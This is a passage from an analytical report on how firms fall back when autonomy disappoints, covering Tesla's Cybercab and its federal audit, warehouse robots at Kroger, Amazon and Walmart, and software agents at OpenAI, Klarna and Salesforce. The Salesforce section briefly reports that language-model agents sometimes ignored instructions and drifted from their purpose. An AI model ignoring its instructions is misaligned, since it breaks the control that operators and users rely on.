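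The Cybercab was designed only for driverless use, but Tesla also had conventional cars, so its taxi business could work with or without drivers. It opened its robotaxi service in June 2025 with conventional Teslas and put safety drivers in them at first (Condon, 2026, *A Storm of Cybercabs*). When the Cybercab joined the service, Tesla had permission to run 314 vehicles without a driver in Texas, and only 45 of them were Cybercabs (Engadget, 2026, *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*). Most of the others were Model Ys, which have a steering wheel and can carry groups too large for a Cybercab.

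Tesla's robotaxi service is small but growing. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that by early December 2026, Cybercabs were carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to add Miami on December 10. Tesla didn't say how many of the 10 million miles were supervised, but in July it had reported only about 380,000 unsupervised miles. To drive the other 9.6 million without supervision in about five months, a fleet of 314 cars would have had to average roughly 200 miles a day per car. A busy taxi can do that, but it would be a lot for a new service, so some of the miles were probably supervised unless the fleet grew quickly.

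Low demand could also limit the business. Condon cites a Pew Research Center survey in which seven in ten American adults said they were not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, riding in a driverless car. But the remaining quarter or so could still fill far more taxis than Tesla has.

The cheaper models that Musk cancelled are harder to judge, because nobody can know how well a $25,000 Tesla would have sold. Tesla's car sales fell in 2025 for the second year in a row, but Condon connects the company's troubles to boycotts over Musk's politics and to competition from the Chinese carmaker BYD. The profit Tesla might have made on the cheaper cars is part of the cost of its bet on autonomy, even if the Cybercab succeeds.

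### When a Cybercab can't drive itself

Tesla classes the Cybercab as an SAE Level 4 vehicle, so the system has to handle its own failures. Passengers can't steer, but they can probably end a trip. According to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), the car is designed to stop driving itself and park if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt or a door stays open.

The Cybercab has a kind of manual control, a virtual joystick on the touchscreen with buttons to stop the car and sound the horn. Two riders, Matthew Skrzypczak and David Moss, posted videos of it in the first week of service, but neither could move the car with it, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). Both cars seemed to be near Tesla charging stations, where staff might need to move a car a few feet to plug it in.

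Police and firefighters can also get control of the car by asking Tesla for it. Tesla's *Cybercab rescue sheet* tells uniformed responders to contact the company's support staff, show identification to a camera on the side of the car and request control to move it briefly to a safer place. If they can't reach anyone at Tesla, the emergency guide advises them to block the car in on all sides, where its cameras can see the obstruction, before doing anything else to it.

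The joystick may be enough to move a Cybercab that is blocking a street, but it adds almost nothing to the car's fallback value, because nobody could sell rides in a taxi steered by swiping a screen. To earn money without autonomy, the car would need a steering wheel and pedals. The emergency guide describes it as "not typically equipped" with them, which allows for versions that have them.

If a Cybercab had a steering wheel and pedals, it would probably be worth more as a private car than as a taxi, because someone who drives to work alone needs at most one spare seat. The fallback would then be a small, cheap electric car, similar to the one Musk cancelled.

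### The federal audit

Tesla may still have to add controls even if its software works well. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards without getting approval in advance, and NHTSA can check afterwards. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it. NHTSA opened its audit on the day service began, partly to find out how much that certification relied on Tesla's own decision that some standards don't apply.

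On September 10, NHTSA followed the audit with a special order, which Tesla had to answer under oath. The order contains 21 requests, according to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). In one of them, NHTSA quotes the rule that a foot control must operate a car's main brakes. NHTSA reminded Tesla that a manufacturer can't certify a car without such a brake as meeting this rule.

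Tesla could defend its certification in at least two ways, and both have problems:

- **Temporary controls:** Tesla might have certified the cars with a wheel and pedals attached and then removed them. But federal law forbids making required safety equipment inoperative, and NHTSA asked how removing the controls would comply with that. The order doesn't establish that Tesla did this.
- **Standards that don't apply:** Tesla might argue that rules written for human drivers don't cover a car that has none. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects this to be the core of its defence. NHTSA is rewriting its standards to allow for automated vehicles, but it insists that the existing ones remain in force until it has finished.

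The argument about inapplicable standards makes some practical sense, since a brake pedal does nothing for safety in a car where nobody is supposed to brake. But if each carmaker can decide for itself which rules don't apply to its design, the standards can't do much to restrain a company that is wrong about its own software.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. The public version of Tesla's answer is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). A company can have good reasons to hide technical details from its rivals, but it's harder to see why the public can't know whether Tesla fitted a temporary brake pedal. NHTSA can read the full answer, so the secrecy matters most to buyers, insurers and cities that have to decide whether to trust the car.

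Lambert reports that Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million if it didn't answer fully and truthfully. That is the price of about 4,600 Cybercabs. If Tesla had already built hundreds of thousands of them, a decision that the car needs a brake pedal would cost it much more than the penalty.

### Zoox and the value of an exemption

Zoox, the Amazon company that refused to put conventional cars in its fleet, self-certified a robotaxi with no human controls in 2022. NHTSA investigated, and after about two years of deadlock, Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption instead. It received one in the summer of 2026, which cleared the way for it to charge passengers, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*.

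Zoox waited about four years between certifying its vehicle and getting permission to earn fares with it. Tesla was collecting fares in Model Ys while it prepared the Cybercab. A legal delay costs a firm much less when it has a conventional car to use in the meantime. Amazon could afford to wait for Zoox, but a start-up with the same vehicle might have run out of money.

An exemption is a poor fallback for Tesla because the law limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year, and Axios reports that Musk's strategy depends on building Cybercabs by the millions. At 2,500 a year, Tesla would need 400 years to build one million. At a price of $29,990 each, Tesla would bring in about $75 million a year.

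Tesla may expect NHTSA to change the rules before the disagreement becomes serious. Its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, described "a great relationship" with the head of the agency. Tesla may be right, but the outcome depends on politics as well as engineering, and a later administration could take a different view of cars already on the road.

If Tesla has to add controls to cars it has already built, the cost grows with each car. At a hypothetical $2,000 a car, refitting the estimated 1,000 Cybercabs covered by the audit would cost $2 million, and refitting 100,000 would cost $200 million. Tesla would save money by finding out early whether the cars need them. But a regulator may find it harder to order changes once 100,000 people depend on the cars, so a company that expects to lose the argument has some reason to build quickly.

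Investors seem to have taken the legal risk seriously. Tesla's shares rose more than 5% on the day of the launch and fell nearly 6% the next day, when news of the audit came out (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*). Share prices move for many reasons, so two days of trading are weak evidence of how much the audit could cost.

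### Selling the Cybercab to private buyers

In November 2026, Tesla invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, with deliveries starting in December. Buyers pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit and must subscribe to the driving software for $299 a month. The car won't run without it. Potter estimates the total at about $65,600 over ten years in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. The subscription covers routine maintenance, including tyres, but not insurance.

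The Cybercab works only inside Tesla's robotaxi zones in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and Tesla can change the zones. If a change excludes the owner's street, the car can't leave home. The owner of an ordinary car that loses its driving software can still drive it manually.

Buyers may not be able to sell the car either. Muller (2026, *Tesla's Cybercab*) obtained the first sales agreements, which bar owners from selling or transferring the car without Tesla's permission. Anyone who does so faces a penalty of at least $50,000, which is more than the car costs. Tesla can also disable the car remotely. The company may only want to stop people from reselling scarce cars at a profit, but these terms leave the buyer with almost no fallback value unless Tesla agrees to a sale or takes the car back.

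Suppose regulators halt driverless operation a year after delivery. By then, the owner has paid about $33,300, which covers the $29,990 car and eleven monthly fees (the first month is included). If Tesla had kept the car in its own taxi fleet, Tesla would own the idle vehicle. Selling the car moves that risk to the customer, except for any refund or refit that the contract or the law requires. A firm that doubts its own product therefore has a reason to sell it rather than operate it.

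Tesla probably isn't selling Cybercabs to pass the risk that autonomy never arrives on to buyers. If it were, it would try to sell as many as possible, but Musk told shareholders on December 3 that it would sell only "a few" that month, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. He expected wider sales in 2027.

Musk also admitted that Tesla hadn't finished the software an owner might need to rescue a stuck Cybercab. He expected it within a week or two. Tesla had opened orders weeks earlier, so it took deposits for a car that wasn't yet ready for private use. A short delay would do little harm to a handful of invited buyers, but taking deposits early would be much more worrying with 100,000 buyers and software that was years away.

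The private Cybercab is weaker than a car that can drive itself anywhere, because it works in fewer conditions, but those limits probably make it safer. Tesla can keep the car on roads where it has tested the software. Nobody has to supervise the car either, and a weaker system is most likely to be dangerous when it relies on a person to make up for what the software can't do.

### Who pays when a private Cybercab crashes

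Muller found it unclear how Tesla and a Cybercab's owner would divide liability for a crash, or which insurers, if any, would cover the car. Making the owner pay for crashes would do very little to prevent them, because the owner can't brake or steer and Tesla does the routine maintenance. By contrast, a driver whom a carmaker makes responsible for watching the road can prevent some crashes by paying attention.

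It would still compensate the victims, which is the main purpose of compulsory car insurance. It could also put some indirect pressure on Tesla. If Cybercabs crashed often, insurers would charge more, and people would pay less for the car. Suppose each car causes $1,000 of harm a year and the owner's premium covers all of it. A buyer who plans to keep the car for ten years should want about $10,000 off the price, ignoring interest. Tesla would then have almost as much reason to prevent crashes as if it paid for the harm itself.

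Relying on insurance premiums works only if insurers can tell how dangerous the car is. A new model has no claims history, and Tesla holds most of the data. Federal investigators are examining why Tesla apparently failed to report some crashes promptly, according to Condon. Premiums in the first few years would be mostly guesswork, and a buyer who badly wants a Cybercab may not care about them. It would be simpler to make the company that controls the software pay for the crashes the software causes.

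### Money paid before the autonomy exists

Musk hopes to send fully driverless software to hundreds of thousands of Tesla's conventional cars in an update, according to Condon, so that owners could rent them out as taxis when they aren't using them. The cars have steering wheels, so until then owners can drive them like any other car.

Suppose someone pays $40,000 for a car and another $8,000 for software that is supposed to drive it unaided one day, and the supervised version is worth $3,000 to them. If driverless operation never comes, they have lost $5,000 but still have a car worth driving, whereas a Cybercab buyer could lose the use of the whole car.

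Taking the money in advance also gives the carmaker a reason to avoid admitting failure. A company that has collected $8,000 from each of 100,000 buyers might have to return $800 million if it announced that the software would never drive alone. If it keeps promising the software for next year, it pays nothing now. If a tenth of the remaining buyers scrap or sell their cars each year and lose any claim to a refund, the most it would have to return falls to about $583 million after three years.

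This can happen even when managers ignore sunk costs completely, because a refund is a future payment that they would still want to put off, though from the outside it looks like escalation of commitment. Avoiding a refund is also a stronger motive than fear of a write-off, because a refund takes cash out of the company.

A monthly subscription weakens this motive. If owners can stop paying when the software disappoints them, the company has to keep it working to keep their fees. With 10,000 Cybercabs on the road, Tesla would collect about $36 million a year. But owners can't use the car without subscribing, so few would cancel over a modest decline in quality.

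The two kinds of car also carry different safety risks. The maker of a conventional car can make it driverless overnight by sending an update and telling owners they no longer need to watch the road. A company that owes that update to hundreds of thousands of customers may be tempted to send it too early. If it waits, owners must keep supervising software that improves every year, the job Bainbridge thought people do badly. The owner of a Cybercab may end up with a car that won't move, but can't cause a crash by failing to take over.

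## Case reports: warehouse robots

Kroger, an American supermarket chain, built eight warehouses in which robots assemble online grocery orders. It closed three of them in January 2026, apparently because too few people nearby were ordering. Even a robot that works well is a bad investment if it has too few orders to fill, so a large write-off on an automated warehouse doesn't necessarily mean that the autonomy failed.

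### Too few orders for Kroger's robots

In 2018, Kroger began working with Ocado, a British company that sells its warehouse technology to other retailers. They planned 20 sites at first, according to Newsday. Kroger later closed three sites, in Florida, Wisconsin and Maryland. These had opened in June of 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to Supply Chain Dive, so the newest ran for about two and a half years.

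Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told Grocery Dive that Kroger had put its robotic warehouses outside cities, where they got too few orders and the drives to customers were long. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warehouse costs $40 million a year and can pack four million orders. Packing costs $10 an order when the warehouse is full, but $40 when it gets only one million orders. A van and driver cost $300 a day and make 30 deliveries in a city, at $10 each, but only 15 where customers live far apart, at $20 each. An order then costs $20 from a full warehouse in a city and $60 from a remote one with few orders. If a shop worker and a courier can handle an order for $25, the company should keep the city warehouse and close the remote one. Faster robots wouldn't help the remote warehouse, because it can already pack four times as many orders as it gets.

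Kroger had also expected customers to accept slower delivery in return for reasonable prices, but Americans valued speed, according to Grocery Dive. The pandemic rise in online shopping didn't last either, an analyst told Mistry in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*.

The technology does much better where there are enough orders. Ocado Retail, a British online grocer, handled 554,000 orders a week in the first half of 2026, up 12.8%, according to Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026). Kroger kept its other five robotic warehouses and ordered more capacity for the one in Detroit. Ron Sargent, then its interim chief executive, said automated sites were getting better results in some densely populated areas.

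Lack of demand is the best-supported explanation for the closures, but the robots may also have been part of the problem. When Kroger (2025) announced the closures, it mentioned only missed financial expectations, but in its *2025 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), it wrote that the three sites "had not met operational or financial expectations". An operational shortfall could mean unreliable equipment, or only that too few orders came through.

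Kroger limited its losses by building in stages. It paused the project in September 2023 to see whether the existing sites would meet their targets, and never built most of the 20 planned sites. A retailer can reduce the risk further by securing online orders before it builds. In July, Ocado Group (2026) announced a warehouse for a European retailer that plans to move its existing online orders there quickly and use just over half of the capacity from the start.

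### Shops as the fallback

If the robots had been unable to pick groceries, Kroger could have hired people to do it in the same buildings, but that would not have fixed the shortage of orders or the vans' long drives. Kroger needed a fallback closer to its customers, so it used its shops. Sargent said that 97% of them could deliver an order in less than two hours. Kroger also relied more on Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats for deliveries, so it didn't have to build its own delivery network.

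The fallback worked only where Kroger had shops. Sargent expected to keep most online customers in those areas, according to CoStar's *Kroger to accelerate store openings as it moves fulfillment to retail locations*. But Kroger had also used robotic warehouses to enter markets where it had no shops, and it gave up the business there. The same warehouse design can therefore have a good fallback in one region and almost none in another.

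Kroger (2026) reports that its online sales grew 20% in the quarter ending January 31, 2026, excluding the markets it had left and some businesses it had sold or closed. This is weak evidence that shops can replace the warehouses, because the three warehouses were open for most of that quarter.

Kroger turned to picking groceries in shops, which is less automated and takes more human work. But many customers could get their groceries sooner, and nothing in Kroger's announcements suggests that it put anyone in more danger to avoid a loss.

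### Why Kroger took the loss

Kroger recorded a charge of $2.5 billion, slightly less than the $2.6 billion it had first estimated. The charge reduced its operating profit for the year from about $4.4 billion to $1.9 billion. On the morning Kroger announced the closures, its shares were up about 1%, while Ocado's fell 16%. Investors seem to have cared more about stopping the losses than about the write-off, which Kroger's managers may have feared.

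Kroger also agreed to pay Ocado $350 million in cash. According to Ocado Group's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025), most of this replaced future fees for the three closed warehouses and for a fourth, in Charlotte, that Kroger decided not to open. Chain Store Age's *Kroger to pay $350 million to automation partner as it scales back* reports that it was unclear whether the $2.6 billion estimate included this payment.

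Before Kroger cancelled the Charlotte site, Ocado expected Kroger to pay it more than $250 million for the three closures, which would reduce Ocado's 2026 fees by about $50 million. Kroger was paying at least five years' fees to leave. A firm deciding whether to close a site should weigh such a payment against the fees it will no longer owe. Paying five years' fees was a good deal for Kroger if it would otherwise have owed ten.

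Kroger expected the closures and other changes to its online business to add $400 million to operating profit in 2026. Part of that gain could come from the write-off. A company normally spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it, and this yearly expense, called depreciation, reduces profit. If $1 billion of the charge was for equipment with ten years of use left, depreciation would fall by $100 million a year, and reported profit would rise by as much without any extra cash. A new chief executive can already blame a predecessor for the loss, and the higher profit in later years is another reason to record it early.

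Kroger changed chief executives before it closed the sites. In January 2025, under Rodney McMullen, the company was still ordering automated freezers for two new warehouses, according to Supply Chain Dive. McMullen left suddenly in March after an ethics investigation, and by September his successor, Sargent, had announced a review of every site. This fits Guenzel's finding that past costs delay a sale most while the executive who made the purchase is still in charge.

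But Kroger had already paused the project and closed three supporting depots under McMullen, so he wasn't ignoring the bad results. Sargent had been on Kroger's board since 2006, so he wasn't a complete outsider either. McMullen might have closed the same warehouses a year later, and the freezers may have been a reasonable bet on making the sites cheaper to run. Kroger eventually took the loss, but we can't tell whether it should have done so in 2023.

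### Depending on a supplier

A retailer that buys an automated warehouse takes on the risk that its supplier will fail. Kroger's five remaining robotic warehouses depend on technology from Ocado. By December 2025, Ocado's shares had fallen back to their level when it went public 15 years earlier, according to Grocery Dive, and the company was still trying to stop using up cash.

If a supplier goes bankrupt, its customers may be left with working robots but nobody to update the software or make spare parts. Another company might buy the supplier and continue the service, but it could charge much more because replacing a whole warehouse system is expensive. Customers can protect themselves by negotiating access to the software and stocking spare parts. This protection costs money even if the supplier survives, and it is worth most when the equipment fits only one building and so has little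 resale value.

### Amazon's Blue Jay

Amazon stopped one of its robot projects much sooner after launch than Kroger did. It introduced Blue Jay, a robot with several arms hanging from the ceiling, in October 2025 and shelved it in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026). Blue Jay could pick items, store them and gather them into orders in one workspace. Amazon was testing it at a site in South Carolina and planned to use it for same-day deliveries.

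Amazon said that Blue Jay could handle about 75% of the types of items at the site, but the share of orders it could complete might be different. If each item in an order had an independent 75% chance of being suitable, the robot could complete only about 42% of three-item orders. That share would be higher if customers mostly bought the types it could handle.

People familiar with the project told Business Insider that Amazon stopped Blue Jay because it was expensive and hard to manufacture and install. The robot may therefore have been good enough at picking but too expensive for the work it saved. Cheaper parts could solve that problem even if it never learned to handle the other 25%.

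Amazon lost little by stopping Blue Jay because it could reuse much of what it had developed. It moved the staff to other robot projects and planned to use some of the technology in a floor-standing system known internally as Flex Cell. It had also spent only about a year developing the robot and was still testing it. According to Tewari's model, companies should run small trials like this when later technology may be much better.

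Amazon's size also helped. By July 2025 it had more than a million robots in its warehouses, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*, so it had plenty of other projects for Blue Jay's engineers. A start-up with only one robot would have had to find another customer or close. But reusable technology and a small commitment probably explain Amazon's quick decision better than its wealth does, because in Guenzel's data, past costs made well-financed firms slower to give up their investments.

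TechRadar also reports that Amazon confirmed Blue Jay was a prototype, which it hadn't made clear when it announced the robot. A company can stop a project with less embarrassment if it called the robot a prototype from the start. Late disclosure also makes it harder for outsiders to know how seriously to take the next announcement.

### Walmart's robots and the people who help them

Walmart has had more trouble with the robots themselves. *For Walmart, Replacing Humans With Robots Is a Multibillion-Dollar Struggle* (Nassauer, 2026) describes a decade of attempts to automate warehouses that employ more than 140,000 people. One of the hardest jobs was unpacking cardboard boxes so that Walmart could ship the items individually. After trying technology that didn't work or cost too much, Walmart and its suppliers designed small wheeled robots for more than a dozen warehouses. Those robots break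 down too often, and the automated systems can't handle some large products, such as big bags of dog food.

Kroger was mainly short of customers, so better robots would have done little for its quietest warehouses, though they would solve much of Walmart's problem. *Walmart Running Into Trouble as Its Super-Expensive Robots Can't Handle the Realities* (Tangermann, 2026) misleadingly presents Kroger's write-off as another example of failing automation.

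Sources at Walmart said that its automated warehouses now spend more on mechanical and electrical engineers than on less skilled workers. This could happen even if automation saved money. For example, a warehouse that used to pay its workers $10 million a year might now pay them $3 million and its engineers $4 million, cutting its wage bill by $3 million. To know whether the robots are worth having, we would also need to know how much they cost and how many items they move.

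Walmart is installing the robots in warehouses that are already operating, which makes the work harder, according to ynet's *הרובוטים של וולמארט לא מצליחים להרים שק מזון לכלבים* (2026). But it still has experienced workers there who can move the dog food the robots fail to lift. If Walmart dismissed these workers as soon as the robots arrived, it would lose much of its fallback. Executives expect fewer warehouse jobs in the long run but no layoffs, because many workers leave each year and growing sales might require a similar number of people.

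On October 29, 2026, three weeks after Nassauer's article, Walmart committed about $6 billion to more automation from Symbotic, a robotics company (EconoTimes, *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement*, 2026). The agreement covers 25 regional distribution centres (Peachey, *Walmart commits US$6bn to warehouse automation*, 2026). Walmart may have good reasons to expect the next installations to work better or cost less, so the agreement isn't necessarily an escalation of commitment. About $125 million of the money is for development, so most of it isn't simply for another attempt at solving the technical problems.

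### How often a robot needs help

When a robot arm can't pick up an item, it can try again, send a picture to a remote operator who shows it where to grip, or leave the item for a worker nearby. A warehouse can therefore use an arm that often fails, as long as the failures don't take up too much of people's time.

Suppose an arm attempts 600 picks an hour and costs $35 an hour to own and maintain. A person costs $30 an hour and can pick 300 items in that time, so picking 600 by hand costs $60. A remote operator needs 20 seconds to help with an item, while a worker who has to walk to the arm needs two minutes. The table gives the total cost of picking 600 items with the arm. The figures are invented and leave out the arm's waiting time.

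| Items needing help | Cost with a remote operator | Cost with a worker who walks over |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $36 | $41 |
| 5% | $40 | $65 |
| 20% | $55 | $155 |

When 5% of items need help, the arm is cheaper than picking by hand if the help is remote, but more expensive if someone has to walk over. The time each problem takes therefore matters as much as how often problems occur. The firm also saves money only if one operator can serve several arms. At 5%, an operator would spend ten minutes of each hour on one arm and could in theory serve six, but some requests would overlap, and arms would have to wait.

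A firm should publish the share of picks that need human help, the time that help takes and the kinds of items the robot handles. Amazon's 75% figure for Blue Jay covers only the kinds of items. A robot that handles three-quarters of item types could need help with one pick in five or one in a thousand.

Firms can also make a system look more autonomous by choosing which human work to count. Shops without tills, such as those with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, use technology to work out what each customer has taken. A person might check an uncertain purchase before the shop charges the customer, or label a recording afterwards to help train the software. Checking purchases is part of the cost of running the shop, while labelling could become less necessary as the software improves. A company and its critics can disagree about how autonomous such a shop is simply because they count different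 work as human review. The shop's autonomy depends on how many purchases people check and what would happen if they stopped, so the number of reviewers alone is not enough to judge it.

### Work pace and injuries at Amazon

Ravindran and colleagues traced part of the rise in minor injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses to the faster pace of work. Amazon's own researchers also studied the link between pace and injuries, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, which describes a December 2024 report by the Democratic staff of a Senate committee.

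In 2021, a team on Amazon's Project Elderwand studied people picking items from robotic shelves. It found that back injuries became more likely as people picked more items, and recommended a limit of 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds without breaks. The team suggested software that would schedule breaks according to each worker's pace and require short breaks for anyone who worked above the limit.

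Amazon didn't make the changes. It told the committee that the software had technical problems, and later said that the proposal had proved "ineffective" in a pilot. Both could be true, since software that schedules breaks badly may not reduce injuries. But the failure of one scheduling program doesn't show that a slower pace would fail too, and Amazon could have tested lower targets without the software.

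An earlier team, on Project Soteria, studied two policies Amazon had adopted temporarily during the pandemic, giving workers more time off and not disciplining those who missed their speed targets. The team concluded that both policies reduced the risk of injury and asked Amazon to make them permanent. According to the Senate staff, company leaders refused because doing so might reduce productivity, then told the team to find ways to raise productivity without making injuries worse.

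Amazon said that a second team had checked Project Soteria and found its conclusions invalid. The objection is serious because the pandemic changed much else in the warehouses at the same time. Amazon also pointed out that a judge had ruled in its favour in July 2024, in a Washington state safety case where the study came up, though regulators were appealing. It called the Senate report selective and outdated. The report relied mostly on interviews with nearly 500 current and former workers, who may not be typical of Amazon's workforce. The internal documents are harder to dismiss as a few people's complaints.

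The Senate staff didn't blame these decisions on a failed bet on autonomy. The robots brought the shelves as Amazon intended, and the dispute was about how fast people should work beside them. If the allegations are right, Amazon put output ahead of its workers' safety, which a company can do even when it has no failed product to protect.

Expecting autonomy soon could still weaken a firm's reasons to protect its workers. Suppose safer picking stations cost $10 million and would save the firm $3 million a year in injury costs. The stations are worth buying if people will pick items for at least four more years, but not if robots will replace them in two. A firm that wrongly expects the robots in two years will leave its workers at the more dangerous stations for longer than it planned, and may make the same mistake again when the robots are late. Nothing in the Senate staff's allegations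 suggests that Amazon reasoned this way. Other firms could avoid the mistake by checking whether a safety improvement would still be worth its cost if the robots came several years late.

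## Case reports and surveys: software agents

By late 2026, software agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their success rate depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do the work of the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in during October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

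OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so better agents may not be the only reason for the rise since March. In OpenAI's figures for January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an evaluation from outside the large AI companies, found that open-ended research was still hard for the best agents. It calls the result tentative and acknowledges that its authors are known for a particular position in the debate.

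The bet on autonomy has therefore succeeded in some kinds of work but not in others. An unreliable agent's value depends on whether the firm still has people who can do the job. The table applies OpenAI's success rates to an invented case in which a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person does the task whenever the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task, with staff | Tasks left undone, without staff |
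|---|---|---|
| 79% | 58 minutes | 21% |
| 46% | 117 minutes | 54% |
| 25% | 155 minutes | 75% |

Even the agent that fails three times out of four saves the staff 25 minutes a task, but a firm that has let its staff go and relies on that agent gets only a quarter of its work done. The table leaves out the price of the agent, which can be high. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. An outside company paying those prices could lose money on an agent that saves a lot of time.

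### What a firm can't easily undo

A failed agent leaves the firm with very little useless equipment. The firm can switch it off, require a person to approve each action, or connect the same program to a better model. A firm that rents the model from a supplier gets most later improvements without a new round of spending, so ρ in Tewari's model is high. Most of the commitments that are hard to reverse are outside the software.

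Staff are probably the hardest to replace. People who have left find other jobs and take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which customers need careful handling or why an old program has a strange exception. New employees can learn this from experienced colleagues, but only if some remain.

Once a firm stops having people review code, the practice is hard to restore because the number of changes to review grows. If five people used to check 50 changes a day and agents now produce 500, the firm would need 50 people to check them all as carefully as before.

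A fixed price can also commit a supplier to losses if its agent needs too much human help. Suppose a supplier charges $2 for each customer request it resolves, even if one of its own staff has to help. The agent costs $0.50 a request, and having a staff member take over a difficult one costs another $6. The supplier makes money only if fewer than a quarter of requests need staff. If 30% do, it loses an average of $0.30 per request, and it can't raise the price until its contracts end. It then has a reason to make its staff harder to reach, or to count a request as resolved when the customer has only given up.

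A firm can break its promises to investors at any time, but doing so is embarrassing and may lower its share price. Software firms are more likely to feel pressure from these promises than from their accounts. Wages and severance pay have already been recorded as expenses by the time an agent disappoints, so there may be almost nothing left to write off.

### Klarna brings people back

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, said that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time employees and handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, according to Fortune (2024). It expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year. In December, it said it had hired nobody for a year.

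In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that putting too much weight on cost had led to "lower quality" and that customers should always be able to reach a person. The change was small at first, though many people took his remarks as an admission that the chatbot had failed. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that Klarna had two new freelance agents and that a spokesperson said it was "very much still AI-first". The chatbot still handled two-thirds of enquiries, according to CX Dive.

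Klarna's savings were real but are easy to exaggerate. In its filing for a stock market listing, Klarna credited the chatbot with saving $39 million in 2024, according to The Information, which called the savings "pitifully small", though they were almost exactly what Klarna had predicted. Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, makes a better objection, which is that Klarna's costs were already falling. Its customer service and operations costs fell by $47 million in the year before the chatbot and by $37 million in the year after. The chatbot could have saved $39 million only if costs would otherwise have risen slightly, which is possible because Klarna's business was growing.

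CX Dive reported in November 2025 that the same costs rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later, although Klarna said the chatbot had by then saved $60 million and was doing the work of 853 people. This increase is also compatible with the claimed savings, because Klarna had 32% more active users and its cost per user fell by about 10%, from roughly $0.49 to $0.44.

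Klarna had a good fallback because it never depended on the chatbot alone. It still paid thousands of workers at an outside company to answer customers, and one aim of its new scheme was to replace them with better-paid freelancers. Inside the company, the fallback was weaker. Klarna's workforce shrank from about 5,500 to below 3,000, mostly because it didn't replace people who left, according to Computer Weekly. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had also laid off customer service staff with institutional knowledge. By September 2025, Klarna was moving people from marketing, engineering and legal work into customer service, according to Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*. Using staff such as lawyers to answer customers is an expensive way to fill the gap, even if they can learn the work.

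The harm to customers seems to have been modest. Leggett said they complained of generic answers and a chatbot that couldn't handle complicated questions, while Klarna said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Both could be right if the chatbot mostly answered easy questions. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it, found it "underwhelming" but noted that it didn't make things up and quickly passed him to a person. Transferring customers early is annoying for them, but much safer than giving them an invented repayment date.

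Leggett suspected that Klarna had cut costs hard to look good before its listing. If so, investors gave it a reason to automate too much. But they didn't stop it from changing course. Siemiatkowski publicly admitted the mistake four months before the shares began trading. Klarna has also become more cautious about new products. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that when the company launched an assistant for shopping, bookings and returns on November 17, 2026, it gave access only to a small group of early users.

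### Salesforce gives its agents fixed steps

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service. It promoted Agentforce, a product for building AI agents, as a way to hand over whole jobs. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, the company then moved towards simple rule-based automation because language models behaved too randomly and sometimes ignored instructions. One executive said the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago". Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that Salesforce replied that this account was an oversimplification.

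Salesforce built an agent to teach its salespeople about new products and quiz them. According to the company's *The “Intern” in the Machine*, the agent began to drift from its purpose as people used it.

In October 2025, Salesforce launched Agent Script, a programming language meant to give customers "more determinism and more control" (quoted in Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents*, 2025). Customers use it to specify the steps an agent must follow, and leave the model to interpret language and use judgement where needed. Salesforce gives loan approvals and patient triage as examples of processes that should run the same way each time.

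This helps because the agent has fewer chances to make a mistake. If an agent must get ten steps right and has a 98% chance at each, it succeeds at all ten only 82% of the time. If ordinary code performs seven of the steps without error, the agent has to get only three right, and the rate rises to 94%. The gain depends on writing the code correctly, since a bad rule for approving loans, for example, will reject the same good applicants every time.

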